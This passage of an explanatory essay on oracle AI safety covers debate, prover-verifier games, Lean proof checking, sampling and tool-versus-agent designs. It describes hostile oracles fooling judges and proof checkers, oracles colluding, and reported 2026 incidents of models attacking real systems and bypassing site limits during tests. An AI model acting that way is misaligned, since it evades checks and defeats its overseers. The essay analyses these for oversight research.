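Other experiments have found a benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced blind acceptance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, for example by highlighting the route. They made little difference when checking them took about as much effort as solving the maze. This fits the chess games fairly well, because it takes a strong player to assess an argument about a king's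 long-term safety, while anyone can see that a highlighted route runs through a wall.

Average accuracy can also be a misleading measure for an oracle. Suppose it gives 100 answers, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. Without explanations, people accept 72 of the good answers and 5 of the bad ones, so they make the right decision 77 times. With explanations, they accept 86 good answers and 8 bad ones, so they are right 88 times. The score rises by 11 points, but three more bad answers get through. That is a good trade if a bad answer wastes an afternoon, but a terrible one if it causes an epidemic. Studies that report only the overall score don't show this increase in accepted bad answers, so the number to look for is how often people accept wrong answers.

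### Training for answers that are easy to follow

If people can use only explanations they can check, developers might train a model to write those. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. In its helpful role, the prover earned a reward when the verifier accepted a correct solution, and in its sneaky role, when the verifier accepted an incorrect one. After each round, the researchers trained the verifier on the new solutions, including the incorrect ones written to pass, and started again.

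Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow, and people checking them in limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes. With the game, people instead became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as its training went on, although they had taken no part in that training. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness.

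The same training also made the sneaky prover better at fooling people, as one would expect, because each new verifier forced it to find subtler errors. Readers therefore can't treat a clear, well-organized explanation as a sign of honesty. The method also relied on problems whose answers the researchers already knew, so that they could tell which role to reward. Developers could train on such problems and hope that the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to questions that nobody can answer. If they didn't know the oracle's goals, they would also have to hope that it intended to answer those questions correctly.

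### Two AIs arguing before a judge

In debate, another AI has the job of finding the flaw. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, a person judges, and the winner gets the reward. In principle, an AI that lies then faces an equally capable opponent with a strong incentive to expose it. Miller and colleagues suggest a chess version in which the friendly and hostile oracles argue in front of the player.

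Debate is also meant to solve the problem of the record that is too long to read. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Beth Barnes explained how one question can break down into many smaller ones. "Where should I go on holiday?" leads to questions about climate, the price of flights and whether a passport is ready, and each of those can lead to more. If every question splits into three, and this happens ten times, there are

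3^10 = 59,049

questions at the bottom. In a debate, the opponent picks the part it thinks is wrong, then the wrong part of that part, and so on. The judge follows one path of ten steps and only has to settle the small question at the end.

The 2018 proposal for debate put this in terms of complexity theory. A judge working alone can efficiently confirm answers to problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers come with a short certificate. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be much larger and includes questions like who wins a board game when both sides play perfectly. No short certificate covers every possible reply in such a game, but a debater can play the best reply and let the judge see who wins. In a small experiment from the same work, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple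 judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Later experiments tested debate between language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue about a story that the judge couldn't see, quoting passages that a program checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested people on disputed factual claims, including some about Covid-19, and found that debate improved their accuracy by about 10% over advice from a single AI. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found less benefit. Debate helped when the judge lacked information that the debaters had, but results were mixed when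 the judge had the same information and was less capable.

An oracle's users would usually lack both the relevant facts and the expertise to understand them. A quotation can settle a debate about a story because the judge understands it immediately, but a judge may need years of biology to appreciate the decisive fact about a microbe. Debate also assumes that the two AIs are opponents. If both could gain by deceiving the judge, as Yudkowsky fears, neither would have a reason to expose the other.

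Even an honest debater with a capable and sincere judge faces a further problem, which Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments. Suppose a liar claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. The liar divides all the possible factors into a thousand ranges and says that each range contains no factor. The honest debater can use a fast mathematical test to learn that the number is not prime, so at least one of the thousand statements must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. If only one range contains a factor, the honest debater has to guess which, with about a one in a thousand chance of being right. The judge sees a detailed argument and an opponent who can't point to an error in it.

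In this case, the honest debater could show the judge the fast test instead. Many questions have no such shortcut, and a liar can choose the form of argument that makes its flaw hardest to find. The liar may not know where the flaw is either, so closer questioning wouldn't help.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other gives a probability for each but doesn't have to say which one is false. They proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof requires the conclusion to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change it much.

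Long arguments often lack that stability. If a conclusion requires 1,000 independent steps to all be true, and each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely. If each step is 99.99% likely, the conclusion is 90% likely. No human judge could tell by reading which figure is right for each step, but the difference is enough to make a doubtful design seem safe to build.

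## Answers that can be checked without being understood

A formal proof avoids this difficulty because a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic, rather than estimating how likely the step is. A computer can do this as reliably for a million steps as for one. People who receive an answer with such a proof don't have to trust the oracle or follow its reasoning.

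### How a proof checker works

A formal proof is a list of statements in a language with exact rules. Each statement must be an axiom, which is accepted without proof, or follow from earlier statements by one of a few rules. For example, one rule allows "B" to follow from "A" and "if A, then B". The checker goes through the list and rejects the proof if any line breaks the rules. The check doesn't depend on what A and B mean.

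Lean, the usual choice for AI-generated mathematics, checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only part of Lean that people must trust. Language models and the rest of Lean can search for a proof by any method, because the kernel checks whatever they find.

Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends on the proof and not on its author. A hostile oracle can flatter a human reader or hide a false step on page 900, but neither trick works on a program that only checks each line against the rules. If the checker has no faults, a proof that passes is just as reliable when it comes from a dishonest oracle.

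Nobody has to read the proof either, and some formal proofs are too long for a person to read. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, fills a few hundred pages of ordinary mathematical prose, but the formal version has hundreds of millions of elementary steps. At 1,000 steps an hour, reading 300 million of them would take a person 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work.

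### An oracle that only proves theorems

Yudkowsky took this idea to its limit in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue between Alice, who thinks a question-answering AI sounds safe, and Bob, who keeps finding problems. Alice starts with an AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon that sends its answers by radio. Bob objects that it could manipulate the people listening, so she limits each answer to a few bits and controls when it arrives to keep the timing from carrying a message. She would use those bits to learn which of two policies is better for the world. Bob replies that a hostile AI could use even that choice to steer the future towards another hostile AI.

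Alice finally proposes a machine that works like this:

1. People choose a mathematical statement in advance and express it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory.
2. The AI looks for a proof and sends it to a checker.
3. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.
4. Thermite destroys the checker.

Bob agrees that this might work. People never see the proof, which matters because whoever writes a long proof has many free choices, and those could carry a message. The AI can't fake a 1, but a 0 might mean that no proof exists, that the AI couldn't find one, or that it found one and withheld it. People should therefore conclude nothing from a 0, which would be difficult in practice. If the AI had proved fifty conjectures in a row, mathematicians would probably take a 0 on the next as a sign that the conjecture was false.

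Bob still objects that the machine is useless, because even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem about prime numbers, wouldn't save the world. He says researchers at MIRI rarely know exactly which theorem they want, so the machine would have advanced their field by perhaps a week or a month. If the AI could also suggest theorems, it would again have a wide channel for influencing people.

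Answers that can be checked without being understood can be useful even if they don't avert a catastrophe. For example, a proof that a bank's software never pays the same cheque twice would be worth having, and people can write down in advance what the proof must show.

The same setup works for other problems whose answers have short certificates. The LessWrong post *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* extends it to every problem in NP. An Arbital reader pointed out that people could also recover a full solution one digit at a time, by asking whether any solution starts with 1, then whether any starts with 0, and so on. A design with 60 yes-or-no features would take at most 120 questions.

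This method is ingenious, but if many designs meet the requirements, it again gives the oracle a dangerous freedom to choose among them. The oracle could determine all 60 features by staying silent whenever a question pointed to a feature that didn't suit its goals. People could prevent this by trying 0 first for each feature and moving on to 1 only after the oracle has proved that no valid design has a 0 there. Only one design can then result, and the oracle can interfere only by stopping the process. But a proof that no such design exists can be impossibly long.

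### Weak links in mathematical software

Not all mathematical software is as strict as a proof checker. Sarma and Hay examined computer algebra systems, such as Mathematica and Maple, which they regard as primitive oracles for mathematics. These programs solve equations and simplify formulas quickly, but they don't prove their results. Asked for the integral of xⁿ, one gave

xⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1),

which is correct unless n = −1. In that case the formula divides by zero, and the right answer is the logarithm of x. Another calculation simplified a fraction before solving an equation, and gave x = 1 as a solution even though the original expression has no definite value there.

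The damage an oracle could do with such flaws depends on how much of the algebra the proof checker accepts without proof. In one experiment, researchers connected Maple to a proof assistant called Isabelle and proved that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards, which neither program could do alone. But Isabelle relied on Maple to expand (x + 1)⁵, so the result was only as reliable as Maple. A stricter system, HOLCAS, makes the proof assistant prove every simplification. Sarma and Hay considered this approach the most trustworthy, but rebuilding a full algebra system that way would mean redoing hundreds of person-years of work.

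They suggested a compromise, in which the software flags each step that relies on algebra and gives it a rough confidence level. That seems useful against accidents but not against a hostile oracle, which could look for the rare cases where a usually reliable program fails. The strict approach probably takes much less work than it did in 2017, because AI can now write much of the code and the proofs.

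### The Yang–Mills proof

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written version runs to 1,147 pages. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the result.

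The committee's paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer settles whether the Lean proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem is the one OpenAI announced. The committee therefore had little need to look for a false step. Its members compared the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the written one.

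Douglas and colleagues found that the theorem was at first slightly too weak. A theorem of this kind states that an object meeting a list of conditions exists. If the list is too short, a different object might meet it too, and OpenAI's list didn't quite establish that the object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on, a problem no proof checker could have detected.

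This example is encouraging because five people could review a result without following its proof line by line. But they were leading experts on the subject and still needed weeks. If an oracle produced a hundred such theorems a month, there would soon be too few suitable reviewers.

### The matrix multiplication proof

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page paper on how quickly a computer can multiply two matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows. Researchers had long conjectured that the exponent could come down almost to 2, but the paper proved that it is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, the school method needs about 10¹² steps, while

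10,000^(9/4) = 10⁹,

apart from a constant factor that could be large.

The proof has two halves, and the first is easier for people to check. It gives a faster method, which mathematicians can study directly. In October, the complexity theorist Amir Shpilka published an explanation with an explicit algorithm, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). The second half shows that no method, including those nobody has thought of, can do better. Testing can't establish this claim, so it depends entirely on the proof.

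A volunteer project rebuilt the Lean code from scratch, and two separate checkers accepted all 95,910 of its definitions and theorems, according to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026). People still had to judge whether the code defines the exponent in the usual way and which of the paper's other results it covers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the machine check of this collection of results as partial.

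Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that one of those other results, which the model proved on the way to its main theorem, solved another old problem, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. The result concerns how many logic gates a circuit needs to decide whether all the items in a list are different. The Lean code proved the bound for a related kind of network but not for ordinary circuits, so Go Check Yourself added a Lean proof connecting the two.

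The discovery was welcome, but it shows how a fully checked answer can have important consequences its owners don't know about. If the unnoticed result had been a way to break a widely used code, the checkers would have accepted it just as readily.

### Whether the statement means what people intended

A proof checker can only confirm the statement it receives. A mathematician who works with Lean gives a neat example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and

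0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, since nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would lead people to look for the cause. Suppose an oracle proves that every bridge of a certain type can carry 40 tonnes, but the definition of that type contains two conditions that no bridge can meet at once. The theorem is true because there are no such bridges, and the proof passes the check, but the engineers learn nothing from it about the bridge they plan to build.

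Experts can usually spot an error in a statement that takes two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to the Xena post, understanding the statement alone requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. The author considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

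That is reasonable if the prover is honest, because a garbled version of a hard theorem is usually false and so has no proof. It doesn't help against a hostile oracle that wrote the definitions, because the oracle could pick a garbled version it knew how to prove. People should therefore settle the statement before the oracle starts work, as Alice does in the dialogue.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, around 38 have code that leaves out the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

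A correct statement can also change meaning later. Large Lean projects build on shared libraries, and if somebody revises a definition in one, every theorem that uses it may still pass while meaning something slightly different. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes this problem in a project that connected two such libraries. Reviewing meanings takes a lot of work, so developers are tempted to treat a successful check as enough and keep building. Guu calls the result "semantic debt" and argues that people must in the end rely on the judgment of maintainers and expert communities. Their judgment is a weaker guarantee than a machine check, but they only have to judge definitions and statements, which are much shorter than the proofs.

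### Whether the checker itself can be fooled

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Mathematicians believe this is true, but nobody had proved it. Lean accepted the disproof, although it was wrong.

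Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem to a bug in the kernel. The release notes for Lean (2026) explain that a malicious program could trick the kernel into accepting a proof of "False", which is never true. Every statement follows from "False", so the bug would have let someone "prove" anything. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

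Nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, should have caught this. It didn't have the same bug, but it had another one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Openwall (2026) quotes Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, as saying that this will keep happening because AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs".

The episode weakens the claim that a proof from a hostile source is as good as any other. Suppose each of two checkers would wrongly accept one faulty proof in a million, and their bugs are unrelated. Both would accept an honest mistake about once in a trillion faulty proofs. A hostile oracle chooses which proofs to submit, so it only has to find one bug in each checker. More checkers would make this harder, and the Lean developers plan to support more independent ones, but nobody can quantify how much they would help.

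Checking a Lean proof can also be risky, because a Lean project can contain programs that help construct the proof, and these run on the user's computer during the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author ran it in an isolated environment, since AI-generated code could in theory delete all of a user's files. A boxed oracle that sent out such a project would be sending out software. It would be safer to let it send only the finished steps in a fixed format, which a simple checker can read without running any code from the oracle.

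### From theorems to software and machines

Even a correct proof of the right statement may not apply to the world. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", meaning that a quantity in them grows without limit. Quanta Magazine reported that Lean, a program that checks proofs, had checked the result. This growth never happens in real water, so the theorem is about the equations, which no longer describe the fluid where they blow up.

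The gap is smaller for software, because a program is already close to a mathematical object. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how an AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean in early 2026 and proved it correct. The theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) returns the original. This covers every file below that size, which testing could not do.

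But a pair of programs that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The AI's version had passed the ordinary test suite as well, so there is no reason to think the AI cheated. The proof also assumes that the underlying software works correctly. In April 2026, programmers were discussing a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that runs compiled Lean programs.

Privacy software had a similar problem. Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to published statistics. The mathematics assumed exact numbers, but computers round them, and Ilya Mironov showed that an attacker could use the rounding to defeat the protection. Lean (2026) presents a newer system, SampCert, whose developers wrote more than 12,000 lines of proof about the program that generates the noise. The proof closed the gap between the mathematics and the software, but only after someone had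 noticed it.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to extend such proofs much further. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that however intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They propose that people run powerful software only if it comes with a proof that it meets a safety specification, and that they build hardware to enforce this. They also hope that research into how neural networks work internally will let people extract what a network has learned in a form they can reason about. An oracle could then write a program and a proof, and people could use the program without trusting the oracle.

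Andrew Dickson replied on LessWrong in 2024 that proofs apply to symbolic models, and that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complicated to model accurately. He also argued that people can't measure the starting conditions precisely enough, and that guarantees about physical devices would need continual inspection. His objection seems right for the bacon microbe, since a proof would need a complete model of the human body, which nobody has. It is weaker for machines that engineers deliberately make simple. A lock or a computer chip has a limited number of states, and its makers can design it to match the model. So far, the clearest progress has been in software.

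### Checking a random sample

Most useful answers have no proof at all, but people may still be able to check some of them at great expense. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested checking a random sample. If 0.3% of an oracle's answers are wrong, the chance that 1,000 random checks all pass is

0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05.

People who find no errors in 1,000 checks can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. They don't need to understand how the oracle works, and the calculation is the same whether the oracle gives 10,000 answers or 10 million.

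Checking a random sample of answers can put an upper limit on the oracle's likely error rate, but not on the harm its worst answer could do. An oracle with an error rate of 0.3% gives 300 wrong answers in 100,000. All 300 might be slightly inaccurate prices, or one might be a design for a deadly microbe. If only one of the 100,000 answers is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including it. People would have to check 95,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding it.

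The oracle must also be unable to tell which answers people will check. Otherwise, it could answer those honestly and lie in the rest. Operators can choose which answers to check at random after the oracle has responded, much like the erasures in the counterfactual oracle, but this doesn't help if some kinds of question never get checked. A capable oracle could recognise that people can test a battery in a week but can't test a fifty-year economic plan. Good results on batteries would then be weak evidence about its economic plans.

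A fair sample must therefore include the hardest questions, which may be the reason people wanted an oracle. If a check takes one team a week, 1,000 checks would take that team about 20 years. People must also wait for the result before acting on a sampled answer, because a check that comes after the answer has caused harm only helps with later answers.

### Comparing several oracles

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also proposed asking several oracles the same question and comparing their answers. The oracles should differ in design and goals, and have no way to communicate. Suppose that two oracles each get one question in ten wrong, that their errors are independent, and that each error is equally likely to be any of 100 wrong answers. They will then give the same wrong answer with probability

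0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or about once in 10,000 questions. For yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, it would happen about once in 100.

It is hard to make two oracles independent of each other. If they were trained on the same books and websites, they will share many of the same mistakes, so their agreement may only reflect their common training material. Operators can test for shared mistakes by including questions where the popular answer is known to be wrong.

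Deliberate agreement is harder to detect. If operators reward the oracles for agreeing, the oracles can agree on any answer that each can work out alone. The truth is a natural choice, but the answer the operators are hoping for would work just as well. Oracles that all want to be released might all give the answer most likely to get them released, without exchanging any messages. Giving the oracles opposed goals, as in debate, would make this less likely.

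Comparing oracles' answers also works poorly for designs. Honest oracles asked to design a battery would probably produce different designs, so disagreement wouldn't indicate that any of them was lying. The operators could choose one design and ask every oracle whether its seals will fail within ten years, which has a single right answer, but they would first have to think of asking about the seals.

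## What people do with the answers

Checks on an oracle's answers protect people only while they are willing to wait for the results. Even if the oracle stays boxed, people who get good answers every day have reasons to stop waiting, and they can also pass the answers to a program that acts on them immediately.

### Software that only recommends

In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had ignored how most software works. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick the driver, because it has no overall quantity to maximise.

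Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the existing data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user what it found, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other good options. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he thought they could leave out the instruction to act, even in a superhuman AI. He contrasted a tool, which would have no motivations, with a boxed oracle, which he took to be an agent that people either confine or carefully design to be motivated to help.

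*Tools versus agents*, a forum post about the proposal, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and keep everyone young. An agent might carry out the first plan, while a tool would let its user reject it. The example is a little too easy, because the first plan is obviously murderous. If the AI proposed a cure and its summary left out a harmful side effect, the user couldn't tell it from the good plan.

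Some critics objected that a tool would need to act to gather data. Karnofsky replied that it could take its data as fixed and recommend how to collect more. People could then stop reviewing some recommendations once these had proved reliable. That seems a sensible way to run a data project, but it would also gradually turn the tool into an agent.

### The difficulty of explaining a plan

Yudkowsky doubted that calling an AI a "tool" removed much of the problem. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the post with Karnofsky's full critique, he wrote that getting the mathematics right for a tool isn't much easier, even if a tool "sounds safer" in English. He did not deny that there might be some difference in safety.

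His longer reply focused on how the tool explains its result. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. Nobody can read that, so the program needs a rule for choosing a shorter explanation. Suppose the rule is to pick the explanation that will give the user the most accurate beliefs. The program must then model the user, predict the effect of each explanation and choose by that effect, which is what an agent does.

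A reader gave an example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost, all as the program predicted.

The objection is weak for Google Maps, which shows routes in the same way to every driver. A more capable tool could also report its results in a fixed format, without modelling its reader. But the harder the question, the less a person is likely to learn from a fixed format. Developers would then have to choose between reports that few people can understand and explanations that the system selects for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's proposal works best where a fixed-format report is good enough.

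Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally produces advice. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. People notice the software that needs their approval, but much software runs without it because getting approval would take too much time or effort, or add too little.

Karnofsky later came to agree with his critics in part. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) announces his change of mind about the risks of advanced AI, and a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his reasons. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and thought it might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Modern neural networks also seemed far harder to inspect than he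 had expected. He still saw some potential in tools, but now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

The idea of AI without a single goal-directed mind continued in other forms. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objected that most studies of superintelligence modelled it on an idealised human decision-maker, and proposed thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services.

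### Why people prefer agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern accepts that a tool might be safer but argues that people won't keep using it. The essay makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence.

The economic argument for removing people is that they are slow. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. As the AI gets faster, supervision takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and for each one an oracle needs 10 seconds and a person needs 5 minutes to read the answer and carry it out. The task takes 8.6 hours. An oracle ten times as fast would reduce this to 8.4 hours. Keeping the original oracle but removing the person would reduce it to 17 minutes, if a program could carry out each step almost instantly.

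The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked among the programs' suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 players were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. It is hard to justify employing a supervisor who only makes the results worse. But the stakes are higher in a hospital than in a chess game, because a hospital that removes the supervisor loses its protection against rare errors that could kill people.

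The argument about intelligence is that taking actions improves an AI's answers. A researcher who can choose each experiment after seeing the last result often needs far less data than one who must fix the whole plan in advance. An AI that can run tests, look things up and decide how long to think has the same advantage over one that must answer from what it already has. Gwern adds that an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. Armstrong uses similar reasoning to argue that oracles are strictly safer, since taking options away from a system limits the harm it can do as well as the good.

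This advantage must vary by subject. It is probably small in pure mathematics, where a system can make a lot of progress just by thinking, and large in biology, where somebody has to do experiments.

Gwern also questions whether Google Maps is as passive as it looks. It only displays routes, but so many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic and sometimes make it worse for everyone.

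Karnofsky had considered the worry that developers would build agents to outrace their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of short-sighted greed and wouldn't stop to use a theory of safe AI either, so the remedy would be to prevent such people from launching agents. He assumed that building an agent would look reckless at the time, but agents became an ordinary commercial product. In the highlights Wiblin published from their interview, Bengio describes the situation as a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each company or country acts rationally by cutting corners on safety to stay in the race, and the result is bad for everyone.

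### Turning an oracle into an agent

It takes very little to turn an oracle into an agent. A short program can do it:

1. A person gives the program a goal, such as increasing a shop's sales.
2. The program sends the oracle this goal and a record of everything that has happened so far, and asks what to do next.
3. The oracle answers with an instruction that the program can carry out, such as an email to send or a price to change.
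4. The program carries out the instruction, adds the result to the record and returns to step 2.

The oracle only answers questions here, but together the oracle and the program pursue a goal and adjust when circumstances change, so the pair is an agent. Karnofsky treats the two steps as separate. If programmers can easily replace "carry out the action" with "display the action", they can reverse the change just as easily.

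The loop also removes several of the protections described earlier. Nobody reads the answer and decides whether to act on it. Resetting the oracle after each answer no longer prevents long-term plans, because the program's record replaces the oracle's memory. Limiting the oracle to a short list of harmless-looking answers gives little protection either, since a loop that gets "left", "right" or "stop" ten times a second can steer a lorry.

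A system administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described routinely writing programs that answer a question and, once they do so reliably, giving them the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression", but added that they had learned to build programs that don't cause a mess only through long experience and many errors, and that their programs still cause surprises.

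Leading models in late 2026 can work as agents for long stretches. Roughly, the model writes text, and a surrounding program turns some of that text into actions and reports the results to the model. Developers train these models to act, by rewarding them for completing tasks with software tools, rather than converting finished oracles into agents. A converted oracle might behave better, because its training didn't reward it for what happened at the end of a long task. It could still do harm if someone gave it a bad goal or if its advice was wrong.

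### An honest predictor inside an agent

Bengio now intends to make this conversion himself. In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that he had put too much emphasis on Scientist AI having no goals of its own, given that the world demands agents. He explained that people can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. A program can ask this question about many possible actions and use the answers to choose one.

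The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that critics had argued against the plan because this conversion is so easy. Bengio hopes to keep the safety guarantees by applying similar mathematics to the agent. He sees over-optimisation as the main danger, where a search for the best-rated action picks one that the predictor has mistakenly rated too highly.

For example, suppose the predictor wrongly gives top marks to one harmful action in a million. A program that considers ten actions has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting such an error. A program that considers ten million actions will meet at least one with a probability of

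1 − 0.999999^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995,

and because the mistaken rating is so high, the program will probably choose that action. The predictor is equally accurate in both cases.

One of Bengio's remedies is for the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is. The system could then reject any action whose rating is unreliable. This should help with unfamiliar actions, but not with the rare actions that the predictor rates wrongly with high confidence, and a thorough search may find those. LawZero's published safety case does not cover agents built on the predictor, so the guarantee for such agents is still a research aim.

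### What the 2026 incidents show

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that models had reached real systems during safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, so Anthropic's models didn't have to break out, unlike the OpenAI model described earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access.

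When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, one of the models still took offensive actions, which suggests that the models did not act only because they believed the instructions. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow, since the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given and in some cases tried to stop.

Later that year, Anthropic found that its model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. The company then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

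Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September, gives two causes for this behaviour. The first is the imitation of human writing, which he had already blamed for drives such as self-preservation. The second is reinforcement learning, which trains a model to choose actions that achieve goals, and so can lead it to seek instrumental goals such as staying in operation and gaining control. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change their training methods.

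He presents these ideas as hypotheses, and the incidents are a weak test of them. He describes agents that coordinated and tried to avoid detection, whereas Anthropic found neither in the hacking exercises it examined. His two causes are also hard to separate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he attributed the tendency of some models to protect other models mainly to imitation, because he couldn't see how protecting them would earn a reward. In his September essay, he explains cooperation between agents as a rational result of seeking rewards when their goals overlap. If both causes matter, a developer would have to remove both, as Scientist AI is meant to do.

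Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that people made mistakes in setting up the isolation for some evaluations, and that models used those mistakes. It reports no case, in the evaluations it reviewed, of a model breaking through the company's own isolation software. Even if each new set-up has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a connection open, the chance of at least one open connection in 1,000 set-ups is about 63%. A laboratory therefore needs to test its isolation from outside for each new set-up, however well it is designed.

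All of these systems were agents, not oracles. An oracle that produces only text can do much less with a connection someone leaves open by mistake, because no program turns its text into network traffic unless somebody has put the oracle in a loop like the one above.

### The owner of a perfect oracle

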